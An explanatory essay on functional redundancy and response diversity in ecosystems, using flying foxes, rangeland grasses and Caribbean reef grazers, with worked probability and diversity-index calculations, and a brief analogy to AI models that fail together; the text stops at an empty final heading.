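# Response diversity and functional redundancy: how to tell whether species, or AI models, back each other up

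## Doing the same job and reacting differently: the two ideas

In ecology, a group of species has functional redundancy when several of them do the same job, such as pollinating flowers or grazing algae off a reef. It has response diversity when those species react differently to a change in their surroundings. Ecologists distinguish the two because having many species that do the same job gives little protection if one drought, disease or fishery can remove them all. A similar concern applies to AI models sold under different brands but developed from overlapping data and methods, because a customer who keeps a second model in reserve needs it to work when the usual one fails.

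In lakes, many species of zooplankton (small drifting animals) feed on phytoplankton (microscopic algae). Folke, Carpenter and colleagues (2004), drawing on earlier lake research, report in *Regime Shifts, Resilience, and Biodiversity in Ecosystem Management* that when a lake turns acid, some of these species decline but others tolerate the low pH and keep feeding, so the grazing continues. If every species had been equally sensitive to acid, ten would have sustained the grazing no better than one, so counting the species beforehand could not have shown whether it would continue.

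### The vocabulary

An ecosystem function is a process that organisms carry out together. In *Response diversity determines the resilience of ecosystems to environmental change*, Mori, Furukawa and Sasaki (2013) describe it in terms of the changes in energy and matter that biological activity causes, and give plant growth, nutrient uptake and decomposition as examples. Species that contribute to a function in a similar way form a functional group, such as pollinators, grazers, nitrogen fixers or seed dispersers. Functional redundancy measures how many species, or how much of a community, performs the same function.

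The number of species doing a particular job can be small even where species are abundant. The coral reefs of the Indo-Pacific have over 3,000 recorded species of fish, yet Bellwood, Hoey and Choat, in *Limited functional redundancy in high diversity systems*, document regional changes in how reefs function after the overfishing of just one, the giant humphead parrotfish. Each of these fish swallows more than five tonnes of reef carbonate a year, almost half of it living coral, and evidently no other species did this on the same scale. A functional group can even be empty. Parts of Hawaii had no native nitrogen-fixing species. According to Folke and colleagues, the introduced tree *Myrica faya* can raise nitrogen inputs there up to five times, which makes it easier for other exotic species to establish themselves.

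A disturbance is an event or pressure that kills organisms or disrupts the conditions they live in. In a paper on coral reefs, Nyström, Folke and Moberg (2000) distinguish pulse events, which are short shocks, from persistent disturbance and chronic stress. They argue that human activity turns pulses into longer-lasting disturbances. A shock that once allowed renewal may then hinder it.

Stability is how steady the level of a function stays over time. Ecologists have used the word "resilience" in two senses. In a 1973 paper, C. S. Holling used it to mean the amount of disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts into a different state. The other sense, engineering resilience, is how quickly a system returns to equilibrium after a shock. Folke and colleagues build on Holling's sense and define resilience as the capacity to absorb disturbance and reorganise while keeping essentially the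 same function, structure, identity and feedbacks.

Shallow lakes show why speed of return can be the less useful measure. In clear water, beds of rooted plants hold the sediment down. If heavy inputs of phosphorus feed enough phytoplankton to shade those plants out, waves stir up the bare sediment, phosphorus returns to the water, and the lake may stay murky even after people cut the inputs. The lake then has no old equilibrium to return to, so measuring its speed of return is no use. The murky state is itself resilient, so resilience is not always welcome. In *Response diversity as a sustainability strategy*, Walker, Crépin and colleagues likewise regard response diversity as neither good nor bad in itself, since it can help to maintain a state that nobody wants.

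Palumbi et al. (2008), reviewing marine ecosystems, divide resilience into resistance, recovery and reversibility. Applied to a single species, this suggests two ways of protecting a function. The species may withstand the shock, or it may decline and then grow back quickly enough to perform the function again.

### From redundant species to response diversity

The ecologist Brian Walker published an article on biological diversity and "ecological redundancy" in 1992 and returned to the subject in 1995. According to Mori and colleagues' summary of this work, different species often affect an ecosystem process in similar ways, so the extinction of one of them may not markedly change how the ecosystem functions. They limit this claim to a single function under one set of environmental conditions, and they insist that it does not justify the erosion of biodiversity.

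Redundant species can help keep an ecosystem function running. Shahid Naeem's 1998 work on redundancy and reliability explained how: when a species disappears, another with similar effects can grow or become dominant and compensate for the loss. The word "redundant" can obscure this because it suggests surplus, which a manager might decide to remove.

However, this argument works only if the replacement survives whatever removed the original. Several ecologists were working on this problem by the end of the decade. Folke and colleagues cite Chapin and co-workers (1997) and Norberg and co-workers (2001) for the claim that variation in species' responses within functional groups is critical to resilience. In 1999 Yachi and Loreau gave a mathematical form to the insurance hypothesis, the claim that diverse communities keep functioning because some species hold steady or gain when others decline.

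In *Response diversity, ecosystem change, and resilience*, Elmqvist, Folke and colleagues (2003) named the missing condition response diversity and defined it as the "diversity of responses to environmental change among species contributing to the same ecosystem function". Much of the idea was already familiar, but the definition was useful because it specified which species and which differences to compare. Only species that contribute to the same function count, so a forest full of beetles, birds and fungi may still have no response diversity among its seed dispersers. Those species must also differ in how they react to a change. For example, two grasses that differ in height, colour and flowering date may still die in the same drought.

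The 2003 paper emphasised the period after a disturbance, when an ecosystem renews and reorganises itself, and urged managers to consider response diversity when they plan restoration. It argued, fairly cautiously, that response diversity "may contribute considerably" to resilience, using examples from land and water at several scales of space and time. A decade later, Mori and colleagues found that researchers had still rarely quantified response diversity, and later authors have disputed how to define it.

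The 2004 review by Folke and colleagues, which shares three authors with the 2003 paper, distinguishes real from apparent redundancy. Where redundancy is real, adding more species does not improve the system's performance, and if those species also react alike to change, they add nothing to its insurance value. Where redundancy is only apparent, the species look interchangeable in ordinary conditions but differ in what they can withstand. This runs against ordinary usage, since most people would call a spare that works in an emergency the real one. *Assessing and managing freshwater ecosystems vulnerable to environmental change* likewise calls species "truly redundant" if they have similar traits and interact with their environment at the same scale, and so can be expected to respond alike.

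Mori and colleagues use a hypothetical community to show that a functional group's size can be a poor guide to whether it will survive. Each species in the community's seven groups has a high, medium or low vulnerability to some external pressure. Low pressure kills the highly vulnerable species, eliminating two groups that contain no others. Moderate pressure also kills the species of medium vulnerability, eliminating three more groups. The two remaining groups are reduced to their low-vulnerability species. A group with many members can therefore disappear before a group with few, if the smaller group includes a species that tolerates the pressure.

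### The four examples

Leslie and McCabe (2013), in *Response Diversity and Resilience in Social-Ecological Systems*, list the main cases from the 2003 paper: flying foxes, rangeland grasses, freshwater animals that consume organic waste, and coral reef grazers. Some of these cases are considerably stronger evidence than others.

Flying foxes, which are large fruit bats, are the main pollinators and seed dispersers on South Pacific islands, where there are few animal species, according to Cox, Elmqvist and Pierson in *Flying Foxes as Strong Interactors in South Pacific Island Ecosystems*. They hypothesize that the bats' extinction could cause a cascade of plant extinctions. After a cyclone or a fire, the bats help a damaged forest regrow by bringing in seeds from its surroundings. But cyclones also kill the bats. The wind strips the trees of food, many bats starve, and people may hunt more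 of them. *Effects of Cyclone Waka on flying foxes (Pteropus tonganus)* reports that less than 20% of the population of one species, *Pteropus tonganus*, remained six months after the cyclone passed over the Vava'u Islands of Tonga in December 2001.

Samoa has that species and a second, *P. samoensis*. Pierson, Elmqvist and colleagues (1996), in *Effects of Tropical Cyclonic Storms on Flying Fox Populations*, studied both after two severe storms and described differences in how they behaved. This is response diversity in a group of only two species, and it offers some chance that one will keep carrying seeds when the other cannot. However, a difference in behaviour does not show whether enough bats survive to do that work.

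In semi-arid rangelands, the function is growing forage under grazing. Rainfall there varies so much that plant production in savannas can differ tenfold from one year to the next. Folke and colleagues, drawing on a 1999 study by Walker, Kinzig and Langridge, argue that the less common grasses keep production going, because each copes with a different combination of rain and grazing pressure and they replace one another over time. Someone who wants the highest yield will favour the most productive grasses and regard these less common ones as redundant.

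Drought combined with high livestock numbers kills perennial grasses, and woody seedlings flourish when good rains follow. If heavy grazing continues, too little grass builds up to fuel the fires that would kill the shrubs, and the land may stay woody for 30 or 40 years.

In the freshwater example, animals that consume organic waste differ in their sensitivity to acidification and to organic pollution. Elmqvist and colleagues cite, among other works, a study of acidified headwater streams by Dangles and Guérold and a 1964 account of how the Trent River Board, in England, classified streams biologically. Classifying pollution this way depends on species responding differently to it. If every species disappeared at the same level of pollution, an inspector could tell only whether a stream was above or below that level. Acid and organic waste are also separate threats, so a group of consumers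 may include several species that tolerate one and none that tolerate the other.

### The Caribbean reef

The reef is the example in which protection failed. Fish and other herbivores keep algae down, leaving open surfaces where coral larvae can settle after a hurricane. Folke and colleagues group these herbivores, most of them fishes, by their role in this recovery. Bioeroders remove dead coral and expose hard reef for new settlement. Grazers remove seaweed that would overgrow or shade the corals. Scrapers crop algae and sediment closely, which helps young corals settle and survive.

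Overfishing reduced the herbivorous fishes of the Caribbean. Sea urchins then multiplied and became the main grazers, so the reefs remained dominated by coral. An observer who looked only at coral and algae might have seen little wrong, but grazing now depended largely on one species, *Diadema antillarum*. A disease then spread through the region and cut urchin numbers to roughly one hundredth of what they had been. The urchins' high densities may have contributed to the die-off. *Sea urchin Diadema*, a study of the animal's role on both sides of the Atlantic, dates the die-off to 1983–1984 and describes abundant growth of erect algae as a major consequence. The algae still dominated two decades later, when Folke and colleagues wrote.

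Response diversity did protect these reefs once. Fishes and urchins both grazed the reefs but reacted in opposite ways to fishing, with urchins increasing as fishes declined. The fishes would presumably have withstood the later urchin disease, but fishing had already left too few of them to keep up the grazing when the urchins died.

The loss of grazing explains only part of the decline of Caribbean corals. Adam et al. (2015) also name several major hurricanes and an epidemic of coral disease in the early 1980s, and list declining water quality among the later causes, although nutrients and sediment had been running off the land well before the urchins died. The reef record is therefore good evidence of how a function can lose its last provider, but weaker evidence of how much coral would have survived if the urchins had lived.

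A reef depends on other groups besides its grazers. *Redundancy and Response Diversity of Functional Groups* (Nyström, 2006) covers herbivores, reef-building corals, and the symbiotic algae that live inside the corals. Grazers also differ in how far they range. Urchins and small territorial fish graze one patch of reef, while schools of larger fish range over much wider areas. Walker and colleagues point out that if a local storm kills the less mobile animals, the roaming species can continue to control the algae they eat.

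Urchins eat kelp and can come to dominate kelp forests. In Alaska and the western North Atlantic, where few kinds of predator eat urchins, switches from kelp to urchin dominance have been rapid, widespread and often long-lasting. In southern California, which has more kinds of urchin predator, they have been rare or patchy, and short. This isn't a controlled comparison, because California also has more kinds of herbivore and of kelp, and Folke and colleagues say only that redundancy and response diversity "may contribute" to the difference.

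### Four combinations

Some people create response diversity on purpose. The Turkana herders of northwest Kenya keep cattle, camels and goats, with smaller numbers of sheep and donkeys, and Leslie and McCabe treat the livestock as a functional group that turns vegetation into human food. If an epidemic strikes the goats, the cattle still produce food. When drought suppresses the cattle's milk, the camels may still give some. Raiders who take the camels may miss the cattle, which generally graze in a different area. Because each disturbance affects a different animal, it makes little sense to call a herd, or any other group, diverse in its responses without naming the disturbance.

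The table below sorts examples with that in mind. The entry for Caribbean fishes applies only to fishing and treats the fishes as one group of herbivores, although their roles in recovery differ. A single species cannot have response diversity under the 2003 definition, which compares species with one another.

| | Low response diversity | High response diversity |
|---|---|---|
| **High redundancy** | Herbivorous fishes of the Caribbean under heavy fishing: a group of species that declined together | Grasses of semi-arid rangelands under changing rain and grazing: many species that replace one another over time |
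| **Low redundancy** | The urchin *Diadema antillarum* on overfished Caribbean reefs: one main grazer, which a disease almost eliminated | The two flying foxes of Samoa after cyclones: few seed dispersers, but with different reactions to the storms |

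## Why species that fail together give little protection

Suppose four grasses supply the forage on a pasture, and each has a 20% chance of dying out there in a severe drought. If the grasses die out independently, the chance of losing all four is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or one severe drought in 625. If all four have identical tolerance, a drought that kills one kills them all, so the chance is 0.2, or one in five.

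In both cases, the pasture has four grasses and loses an average of 0.8 species per drought. At least one of the independent grasses dies out in 59% of droughts, compared with 20% for the identical ones. The independent grasses still protect the forage better, but only because they rarely die out together.

### Droughts that strike every species alike

Most real groups probably fall somewhere between these extremes. If the four grasses all die or all survive together in half of all droughts, and each lives or dies independently in the other half, the chance of losing all four is half of 0.2 plus half of 0.0016, or about 0.10. The chance of losing every species is 0.2 with one grass, 0.12 with two and 0.104 with three. Adding species beyond four hardly lowers it, and with ten it is still about 0.10.

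If p is each species' risk, n the number of species and c the share of droughts that strike them all alike, the chance of total loss is:

c × p + (1 − c) × pⁿ

Adding species reduces only the second term, which soon shrinks to almost zero. The first term describes what engineers call common-cause failure, in which several components fail from one shared cause. The same arithmetic applies to AI models that make the same mistakes. Shared droughts matter even when they are rare. If only one drought in a hundred strikes all four grasses alike, the chance of losing them all is 0.0036, more than double what it would be if they always failed independently.

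A manager with four grasses and a c of one half would therefore do better to look for grasses that tolerate different droughts than to add more of the same kind. Cutting c to a quarter reduces the chance of total loss to 0.051, which no number of extra grasses could achieve with c at one half. Some pairs of species give more protection than independent ones. If one grass dies out only in very dry years and another only in very wet years, no single year removes both.

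A dry year followed by a wet one could still remove both, so it also matters whether lost species return. If the four independent grasses go through ten droughts and every lost grass recolonises the pasture before the next drought, the chance that the pasture ever loses all four at once is about 1.6%. If lost grasses never return, the chance that none is left after the tenth drought is 63%.

Species may also differ in their risk of dying out. If two grasses die out independently, with risks of 10% and 30%, the probability of losing both is 0.03, compared with 0.04 if both risks are 20%. With four grasses, two at 10% and two at 30%, the probability of losing all of them is 0.0009, compared with 0.0016 if every risk is 20%. Uneven risks therefore make a smaller absolute difference when there are more species. *Biological diversity and probability of local extinction of ecosystems* describes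 a mathematical model with a similar result, in which differences in extinction risk within a functional group made the ecosystem more reliable, but only when there were few species.

### Good years and bad years

Droughts that kill a species are rarer than years in which it grows poorly. For ordinary years, the useful measure is how much the group's combined output varies. Here too, extra species help less if their bad years coincide.

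Variance measures how widely a quantity swings around its average. Let each of n grasses have the same variance, s², and let every pair have the same correlation, r, which is 1 if two grasses rise and fall in perfect step and 0 if their movements are unrelated. To find the variance of their total, add up the n individual variances and then add a shared component, r × s², for each grass paired with every other. There are n × (n − 1) such pairings, because each pair counts twice. Dividing by n² turns the variance of the total into the variance of the average, and the result simplifies to:

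s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding species shrinks the second term in the bracket but does not change the first, r. The table gives the variance of the average as a fraction of the variance of one species.

| Correlation between species | 1 species | 2 species | 5 species | 50 species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| r = 0.2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| r = 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
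| r = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.6, going from five species to fifty lowers the variance only from 0.68 to 0.61. Five species with a correlation of 0.2 fluctuate less than any number of species with a correlation of 0.6.

Negative correlations give even more protection, but the average correlation in a large group can be only weakly negative. Two grasses can fluctuate in exactly opposite ways, so that their total never changes. This isn't possible for every pair in a group of three, and the average correlation between pairs in a group of five cannot fall below −0.25.

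The grasses in the row for r = 0 do not help one another, yet their average becomes steadier as their number rises because their unrelated ups and downs partly cancel. *The statistical inevitability of stability-diversity relationships in community ecology* argues that, because of this averaging, such measures of stability will "essentially always rise with species diversity". A steadier total therefore does not prove that some species grew because others declined.

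The formula assumes that the species have equal variances, contribute equally to the function and are all equally correlated. It also assumes that adding species changes none of this, although a new species may compete with the others and change how much they fluctuate. *Understanding diversity–stability relationships* (Thibaut, Connolly and He, 2012) avoids most of these assumptions by using a synchrony index. The index divides the variance of the group's total abundance by the variance the total would have if the same species fluctuated in perfect synchrony. It is 0 when the total never changes and 1 when the species are perfectly synchronized. For identical species, it equals the bracketed term in the formula above.

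Communities with the same average correlation can have different values of this index, depending on which species fluctuate together. For example, a community might have two grasses whose abundance typically swings by 10 units and a third whose abundance swings by 1, with one pair correlated at 0.9 and the other two pairs uncorrelated. The average correlation is 0.3 whichever pair is correlated. But the index is 0.86 if the correlated pair is the two volatile grasses, and 0.50 if it is one volatile grass and the stable one.

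Thibaut and colleagues also show that the relative variability of the whole group depends only on the synchrony index and the average variability of the species, weighted by abundance. A rare grass with an unusual response therefore does little to steady the total unless it can become common when the others decline.

### The insurance hypothesis as a model

So far the group's output has been the average of its members' outputs. Yachi and Loreau (1999), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem productivity in a fluctuating environment*, also worked out what happens when the species that is doing best takes over. Their model represents a fluctuating environment, where conditions repeatedly rise above and fall below a long-term average, by letting each species' productivity vary at random between 0 and 1.

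For each number of species, the model builds many ecosystems by drawing species at random from a pool, so that the results do not depend on one particular combination. One of two rules then sets each ecosystem's productivity. Under "equivalence", the species do not affect one another, and the ecosystem's productivity is their average. Under "dominance", competition is so strong that the most productive species at each moment determines the ecosystem's productivity. Yachi and Loreau think dominance is likely in grasslands where a single resource limits growth, and they expect most real ecosystems to lie between the two.

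They found two insurance effects, a buffering effect that reduces the variance of productivity over time and a performance-enhancing effect that raises its mean. For example, suppose that species vary independently and are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Under dominance, where the best-performing species sets productivity, the mean rises from 0.5 for one species to 0.67 for two, 0.8 for four and 0.9 for nine. The variance falls from 0.083 for one species to 0.027 for four and 0.008 for nine. Under equivalence, there is only a buffering effect, because good and bad performances cancel out and the mean stays at 0.5 regardless of the number of species.

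If all the species fluctuate in perfect synchrony, neither effect occurs under either rule, and the ecosystem behaves exactly like a single species. Under dominance, any departure from perfect synchrony brings some gain once there are enough species. In the model, it doesn't matter whether the departure comes from physiology, competition or chance.

Opposite responses help most when there are few species. If two species are mirror images, so that one produces 0.8 when the other produces 0.2, the better of the two averages 0.75, compared with 0.67 for two independent species. Adding a third species that copies either of them doesn't raise this average, and the best of four independent species averages more than the better of the mirrored pair. A group therefore benefits from many different responses as well as from two opposed ones.

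### Why fewer species can suffice

Yachi and Loreau call an ecosystem redundant for a process once adding species no longer improves it, and they found that the number of species this takes depends on how much each species' output varies. At one extreme, each species produces either nothing or the maximum, with equal probability. Under dominance, the ecosystem then reaches its maximum unless every species fails at once. Five independent species reach it about 97% of the time and ten reach it 99.9% of the time, so an eleventh would hardly matter. At the other extreme, every species always produces half the maximum, so adding species never increases the ecosystem's output.

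Yachi and Loreau's phrase "the variance of the species responses" is easy to misread. It refers to how much each species varies over time, in a calculation that assumes the species are independent, not to how much the species differ from one another. Response diversity corresponds more closely to the lack of synchrony between species. Ten species that swing from nothing to the maximum together would give no insurance. Wide swings are useful here only because the species doing best at any given time dominates, and they would make the total less steady under equivalence, where all species contribute equally.

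This result matters for conservation because losing many species with little harm can give little warning that losing a few more will do much greater harm. When species vary little over time, as Yachi and Loreau suggest may be true of some tropical ecosystems, productivity should fall gradually as species are lost from an initial hundred. When species vary a great deal, productivity stays close to its maximum through many losses and then drops abruptly. In the extreme case of all-or-nothing species, going from a hundred species to ten reduces average productivity by about 0.1%, while going from three to one reduces it by more than 40%.

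The insurance also requires the species' ranges of performance to overlap. A grass that always produces less than its neighbour contributes nothing under dominance, however different its response to rain. The dominance rule can also overstate the insurance, because it lets the best species of the moment take over at once, whereas a real grass must first grow or spread. Still, *Contrasted Effects of Diversity and Immigration on Ecological Insurance* reports both effects in marine bacteria, and in *Species richness stabilizes productivity via asynchrony and drought-tolerance diversity*, an experiment with trees, greater diversity in drought tolerance went with less synchrony.

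Judging redundancy from a single year can mislead. Mori and colleagues imagine eight species that contribute to one function. In any year six are active and two are dormant, but the dormant pair changes from year to year. A survey in one year would find two species that appear surplus. Over several years the function depends on all eight, because each dormant species will contribute again under other conditions.

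### Seven functional groups under pressure

The argument also applies when a pressure keeps rising rather than fluctuating repeatedly. Mori and colleagues illustrate this with the hypothetical community of seven functional groups described earlier. In their diagram, each symbol is a species. Its shape represents its effect traits, which determine what the species does to the ecosystem, so all members of a group have the same shape. Its shading represents its response traits, which determine how the species reacts to environmental change. Black means high vulnerability, grey medium and white low.

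Groups 2 and 6, which are entirely black, disappear first, followed by groups 3, 4 and 5, which have no white species. Only groups 1 and 7 survive. A group lasts as long as its most tolerant member, so adding a white species can save it, but adding another black species only makes it larger. Species of the same shade disappear together, like the pasture species with identical tolerance.

Having more species does help indirectly, because a larger group is more likely to include a tolerant one. If a quarter of the species in a region are tolerant and a group draws its members at random, the chance of including at least one tolerant species is 58% for a group of three and 94% for a group of ten. But the draw may not be random. Close relatives often feed the same way and tolerate the same conditions, so a group made up of relatives may include no tolerant species.

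The diagram ranks species by their vulnerability to one pressure, so a different pressure would require different shading. It also counts a function as safe as long as one species that performs it survives, even if that species is too scarce to do much.

### When only one species does the work

Nyström treats redundancy and response diversity as two interacting components of a reef's resilience. The need for redundancy is easy to overlook when a community's species react to disturbance in many different ways. For example, twelve species that respond to drought independently, each again with a 20% chance of dying out, could divide the ecosystem's work among themselves in different ways.

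| How twelve species share the work | Chance that a drought eliminates at least one function |
|---|---|
| 3 functions, 4 species for each | 0.5% |
| 6 functions, 2 species for each | 22% |
| 12 functions, 1 species for each | 93% |

The species and their responses are the same in every row. In the last row, eleven species survive, but none of them can perform the function of the twelfth. In the model in *Biological diversity and probability of local extinction of ecosystems*, reliability likewise rises as more species perform the same function and falls as those species have more functions to support. The giant humphead parrotfish is a real example, since the other reef fishes reacted to fishing in varied ways but evidently could not make up for its loss.

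Redundancy also matters because one surviving species may not be enough. Mori and colleagues distinguish density compensation, in which the total number or biomass of organisms stays about the same after a species is lost, from functional compensation, in which the remaining species maintain the process itself. The first does not guarantee the second, since a pasture could fill with plants again but feed fewer cattle than before.

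The four independent grasses looked very safe because the calculation assumed that any one of them could supply all the forage. If the cattle need at least two of the four, the chance of a shortfall in a drought rises from 0.0016 to 0.027. If they need three, the chance is 0.18, hardly better than relying on a single grass. Doubling the number of independent grasses to eight, with three still needed, cuts the chance to about 0.001, whereas with eight grasses of identical tolerance it would be 0.2.

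## Deciding which species do the same job

The calculations so far assumed that four grasses all supply forage. For a real pasture or reef, someone has to decide which species do the same job, and two careful people can group the same species quite differently.

### Naming the function and choosing traits

Species look more alike when their function is defined broadly. Eisenhauer, Hines and colleagues (2023), in *Reconsidering functional redundancy in biodiversity research*, point out that decomposition combines many smaller processes, which most studies do not measure separately. Soil ecologists often call microbes redundant because so many kinds contribute to decomposition, but those microbes may differ in which processes they carry out. Two fungi may both rot fallen wood, for example, although only one can break down lignin, the tough material that stiffens it. Eisenhauer and colleagues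 therefore want researchers to state the exact function and the conditions under which they compare species. Location also matters, because a single soil core mixes microbes that live in separate tiny clumps of soil and never interact, and a microbe cannot take over the work in a clump it never reaches.

The next choice is which effect traits to compare. De Bello, Lavorel and colleagues, in *Functional trait effects on ecosystem stability*, give the mandible strength of grasshoppers as an example of an effect trait, because it determines what they eat and how much. The right traits depend on the function. Floral traits affect pollination, but the leaf traits that govern a plant's resource use do not affect it directly.

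Some traits influence both what a species does and whether it survives. A reef fish's home range, for example, affects which patches it grazes and whether a local storm kills it. If an assessor puts roaming and territorial grazers into separate groups, the members of each group will react alike to storms because she sorted them that way, and her count will miss the response diversity between the two kinds of fish. It is safer to group species only by traits that matter to the function and to consider response traits in a separate step.

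### Sorting species into groups

The simpler procedure is to sort species into groups and count the species in each. Laliberté and co-workers used such counts in a meta-analysis of land use. The counts are easy to understand (a species alone in its group, for example, has no backup), but they depend on where one group ends and the next begins.

Suppose four bees have tongues 2, 3, 7 and 8 mm long, and tongue length determines which flowers they can pollinate. If an assessor groups bees whose tongues differ by at most 1 mm, she gets two groups of two, and each bee has one backup. If she allows a difference of 6 mm, all four bees form one group, and each has three backups. If she allows only 0.5 mm, each bee is in a separate group and has no backup.

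Guillemot, Kulbicki and colleagues (2011), in *Functional Redundancy Patterns Reveal Non-Random Assembly Rules in a Species-Rich Marine Assemblage*, sorted 421 species of reef fish from New Caledonia in three ways. Sorting by diet and adult size gave 20 groups, averaging 21 species each. Adding home range gave 46 groups, averaging about nine species, and then adding school size gave 96, averaging about four. Under all three schemes, the number of groups on a stretch of reef rose with the number of species without levelling off. Guillemot and colleagues concluded that redundancy was low even on a reef this rich in species. Divers saw only 27 to 112 species on any one 50-metre transect, so a species has far fewer potential replacements nearby than the regional list suggests.

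An algorithm can group species by their traits, but the groups depend on which algorithm researchers choose. Ubilla Pavez, Paz and Maynard (2026), in *Functional group classification using consensus clustering*, classified 47,828 tree species by 18 traits. Many of the trait values were estimates, so they generated 50 versions of the data with random errors added, grouped the species in each version, and recorded how often each pair of species was in the same group. Clustering the species by those frequencies produced 42 groups. A different rule for merging clusters produced 34, and the agreement between the two results was 0.51, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

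On average, two members of the same group, among the 42, were placed together in only 39% of the runs. Ubilla Pavez and colleagues still favour groups, because conservation managers can use a list of them without learning complicated indices. The repeated runs at least show which groups are doubtful.

### Measuring similarity without groups

Many traits vary continuously, so de Bello and colleagues think it is often unfeasible to sort species into clear-cut groups, although nitrogen-fixing plants are an exception. The alternative is to measure how much each pair of species differs. A common formula subtracts one measure of diversity from another. *Relationship between diversity and stability of a karst plant community* credits this formula to a 2007 paper by de Bello and co-workers.

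The first measure, Simpson diversity (D), is the chance that two individuals picked at random belong to different species. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the species' shares of all individuals, then:

D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

The second, Rao's quadratic entropy (Q), is the average functional distance between two individuals picked at random. For every pair of species i and j, multiply their shares by the distance between them, dᵢⱼ, and add up the results, counting each pair twice because either species could come first:

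Q = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

The distance between two species is 0 if their effect traits are identical and 1 if they are completely different. If every pair is completely different, Q equals D, so redundancy, D − Q, is zero. Papers use different symbols. Ricotta and Pavoine, in *What do functional diversity, redundancy, rarity, and originality actually measure?*, write S for Simpson diversity. *Functional diversity of soil microbial communities increases with ecosystem development* uses D for Simpson dominance, which is one minus the diversity.

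Four equally abundant species each have a share of 0.25, so D is 1 − 4 × 0.0625 = 0.75. If every pair of species is 0.1 apart, Q is 12 × 0.0625 × 0.1 = 0.075, and redundancy (D − Q) is 0.675. Raising every distance to 0.8 leaves D unchanged but increases Q to 0.6, so redundancy falls to 0.15. The table adds four more communities.

| Community | D | Q | D − Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equally common species, all 0.1 apart | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.675 |
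| Four equally common species, all 0.8 apart | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Eight equally common species, all 0.1 apart | 0.875 | 0.088 | 0.79 |
| Four species, all 0.1 apart, one with 85% of individuals and the rest with 5% each | 0.27 | 0.027 | 0.24 |
| Two pairs of identical species, with a distance of 1 between the pairs | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Three identical species and a fourth at a distance of 1 from them | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

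When one species dominates, measured redundancy drops from 0.675 to 0.24, although the four species are as similar as before. The lower value can understate how well the species back each other up, because the backup often comes from a scarce species that becomes common after the dominant one declines.

The last two rows show a more serious problem. Every species has a backup in the community of two pairs, yet the other community scores higher for redundancy even though its fourth species has none. Counting the members of each group would reveal the species without a backup. So would measuring the distance from each species to its nearest functional neighbour, which Ricotta and Pavoine also discuss. This distance is 0 for every species with a backup and 1 for the one without. *Measuring the functional redundancy of biological communities* (Ricotta, de Bello and colleagues, 2016) also gives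 a way to summarise what each species contributes to the total.

When all the distances are equal, redundancy is D × (1 − d), so it closely follows species diversity. De Bello and colleagues similarly argue that existing redundancy indices in general correlate so tightly with species diversity or functional diversity that they may add little.

Redundancy scores also depend on how distances are scaled. The software used in *Characterising functional redundancy in microbiome communities via relative entropy* takes the square root of each distance by default. This turns 0.1 into 0.32 and lowers redundancy in the table's first row from 0.675 to 0.51. The soil study divides distances by the largest one in each stage of land use, so one very unusual species can make all the others look more alike. So a redundancy of 0.675 does not mean that two thirds of the species are surplus, and scores based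 on different traits or scales are not comparable.

### One function or several

Four plant species might differ from one another by 0.1 in their leaf traits and by 0.8 in their flower traits. If they are equally common, their redundancy is 0.675 for a function that depends on leaves, such as litter decomposition, but 0.15 for pollination. Averaging the two sets of traits would give a distance of 0.45 and a redundancy of 0.41, which is too low for decomposition and too high for pollination.

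The more functions an assessor considers, the fewer species will look redundant. If a species has a 90% chance of having a substitute for any one function, and these chances are independent, it has only a 35% chance of having substitutes for all ten of a set of ten functions. Experiments support this. Hector and Bagchi found that it takes more species to maintain more functions, and White, Hovenden and Barmuta's review of this research, *Multifunctional redundancy* (2023), describes their study as pioneering.

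White and colleagues suspect, however, that researchers sometimes miss redundancy because of how they measure it. They cite a review in which only 3 of 82 studies measured ecosystem functions alone. Most of the others included services such as natural beauty. Because researchers can always add another service, counting services can make every species seem indispensable.

The choice of benchmark can also change the result. In an example from White and colleagues, a function runs at 60 units after a community has changed, and an ecologist requires 60% of the maximum. The function counts as maintained if the maximum is 100, the level in the original ecosystem, but as lost if the maximum is 120, the level one species reached when grown alone. In a study of European forests, having more tree species was associated with more functions when the required level was low, but with fewer when it was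 76% of the maximum. It therefore makes sense to decide first which functions people depend on and how much of each they need, and then to check the backups for each function separately.

### The dispute over redundancy

Many early experiments found that an ecosystem function rose steeply with the first few species and then levelled off. Ecologists took this plateau as evidence of redundancy. Eisenhauer and colleagues object that most of these experiments were too short. In grasslands, the effect of diversity was absent or weak after a couple of years but strong after more than four, and in some long experiments the function rose almost in a straight line with the number of species. They also consider the word "redundancy" dangerous in public debate because it suggests that species are expendable, and would replace it with "functional similarity".

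Redundancy can decline without disappearing. Reich and co-workers followed two grassland experiments, and *Biodiversity and multifunctionality in a microbial community* summarises their results with an exponent. An exponent of 0 would mean that extra species add nothing, and an exponent of 1 would mean that the function rises in proportion to the number of species. The highest values were 0.42 and 0.51. Halving the number of species would then reduce the function by about 25% or 30%, rather than by half.

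Fischer and de Bello (2023) reply in *On the uniqueness of functional redundancy* that sown plots, which researchers must weed to maintain the planned number of species, are a poor guide to how established communities lose species. They imagine three meadows with the same functional diversity. Only the meadow whose nitrogen fixers differ in drought tolerance still fixes nitrogen after a drought. Similarity alone cannot distinguish these meadows, so they want to keep redundancy as a separate concept. They add that engineers value redundancy because it makes systems safer.

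Fischer and de Bello also reinterpret a long-term grassland experiment by Wagg and co-workers, in which the growing benefit of diversity came through asynchrony, with some species increasing as others declined. They take this as support for redundancy, because species with similar effects seem to have replaced one another. This goes a little too far, since the total also becomes steadier when species fluctuate independently.

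Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "redundancy". Eisenhauer and colleagues mainly attack the idea that an ecosystem can lose species without any change in function. Fischer and de Bello defend the idea that several species can have similar effects and so partly replace one another. An experiment in which the plateau disappears counts against only the first idea. "Functional similarity" would also be an incomplete substitute for "redundancy", because it leaves out the number of species. Two equally common species 0.1 apart are as similar as twenty equally common species that are all 0.1 apart, but the redundancy is 0.45 for the two and 0.855 for the twenty.

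### The argument from coexistence

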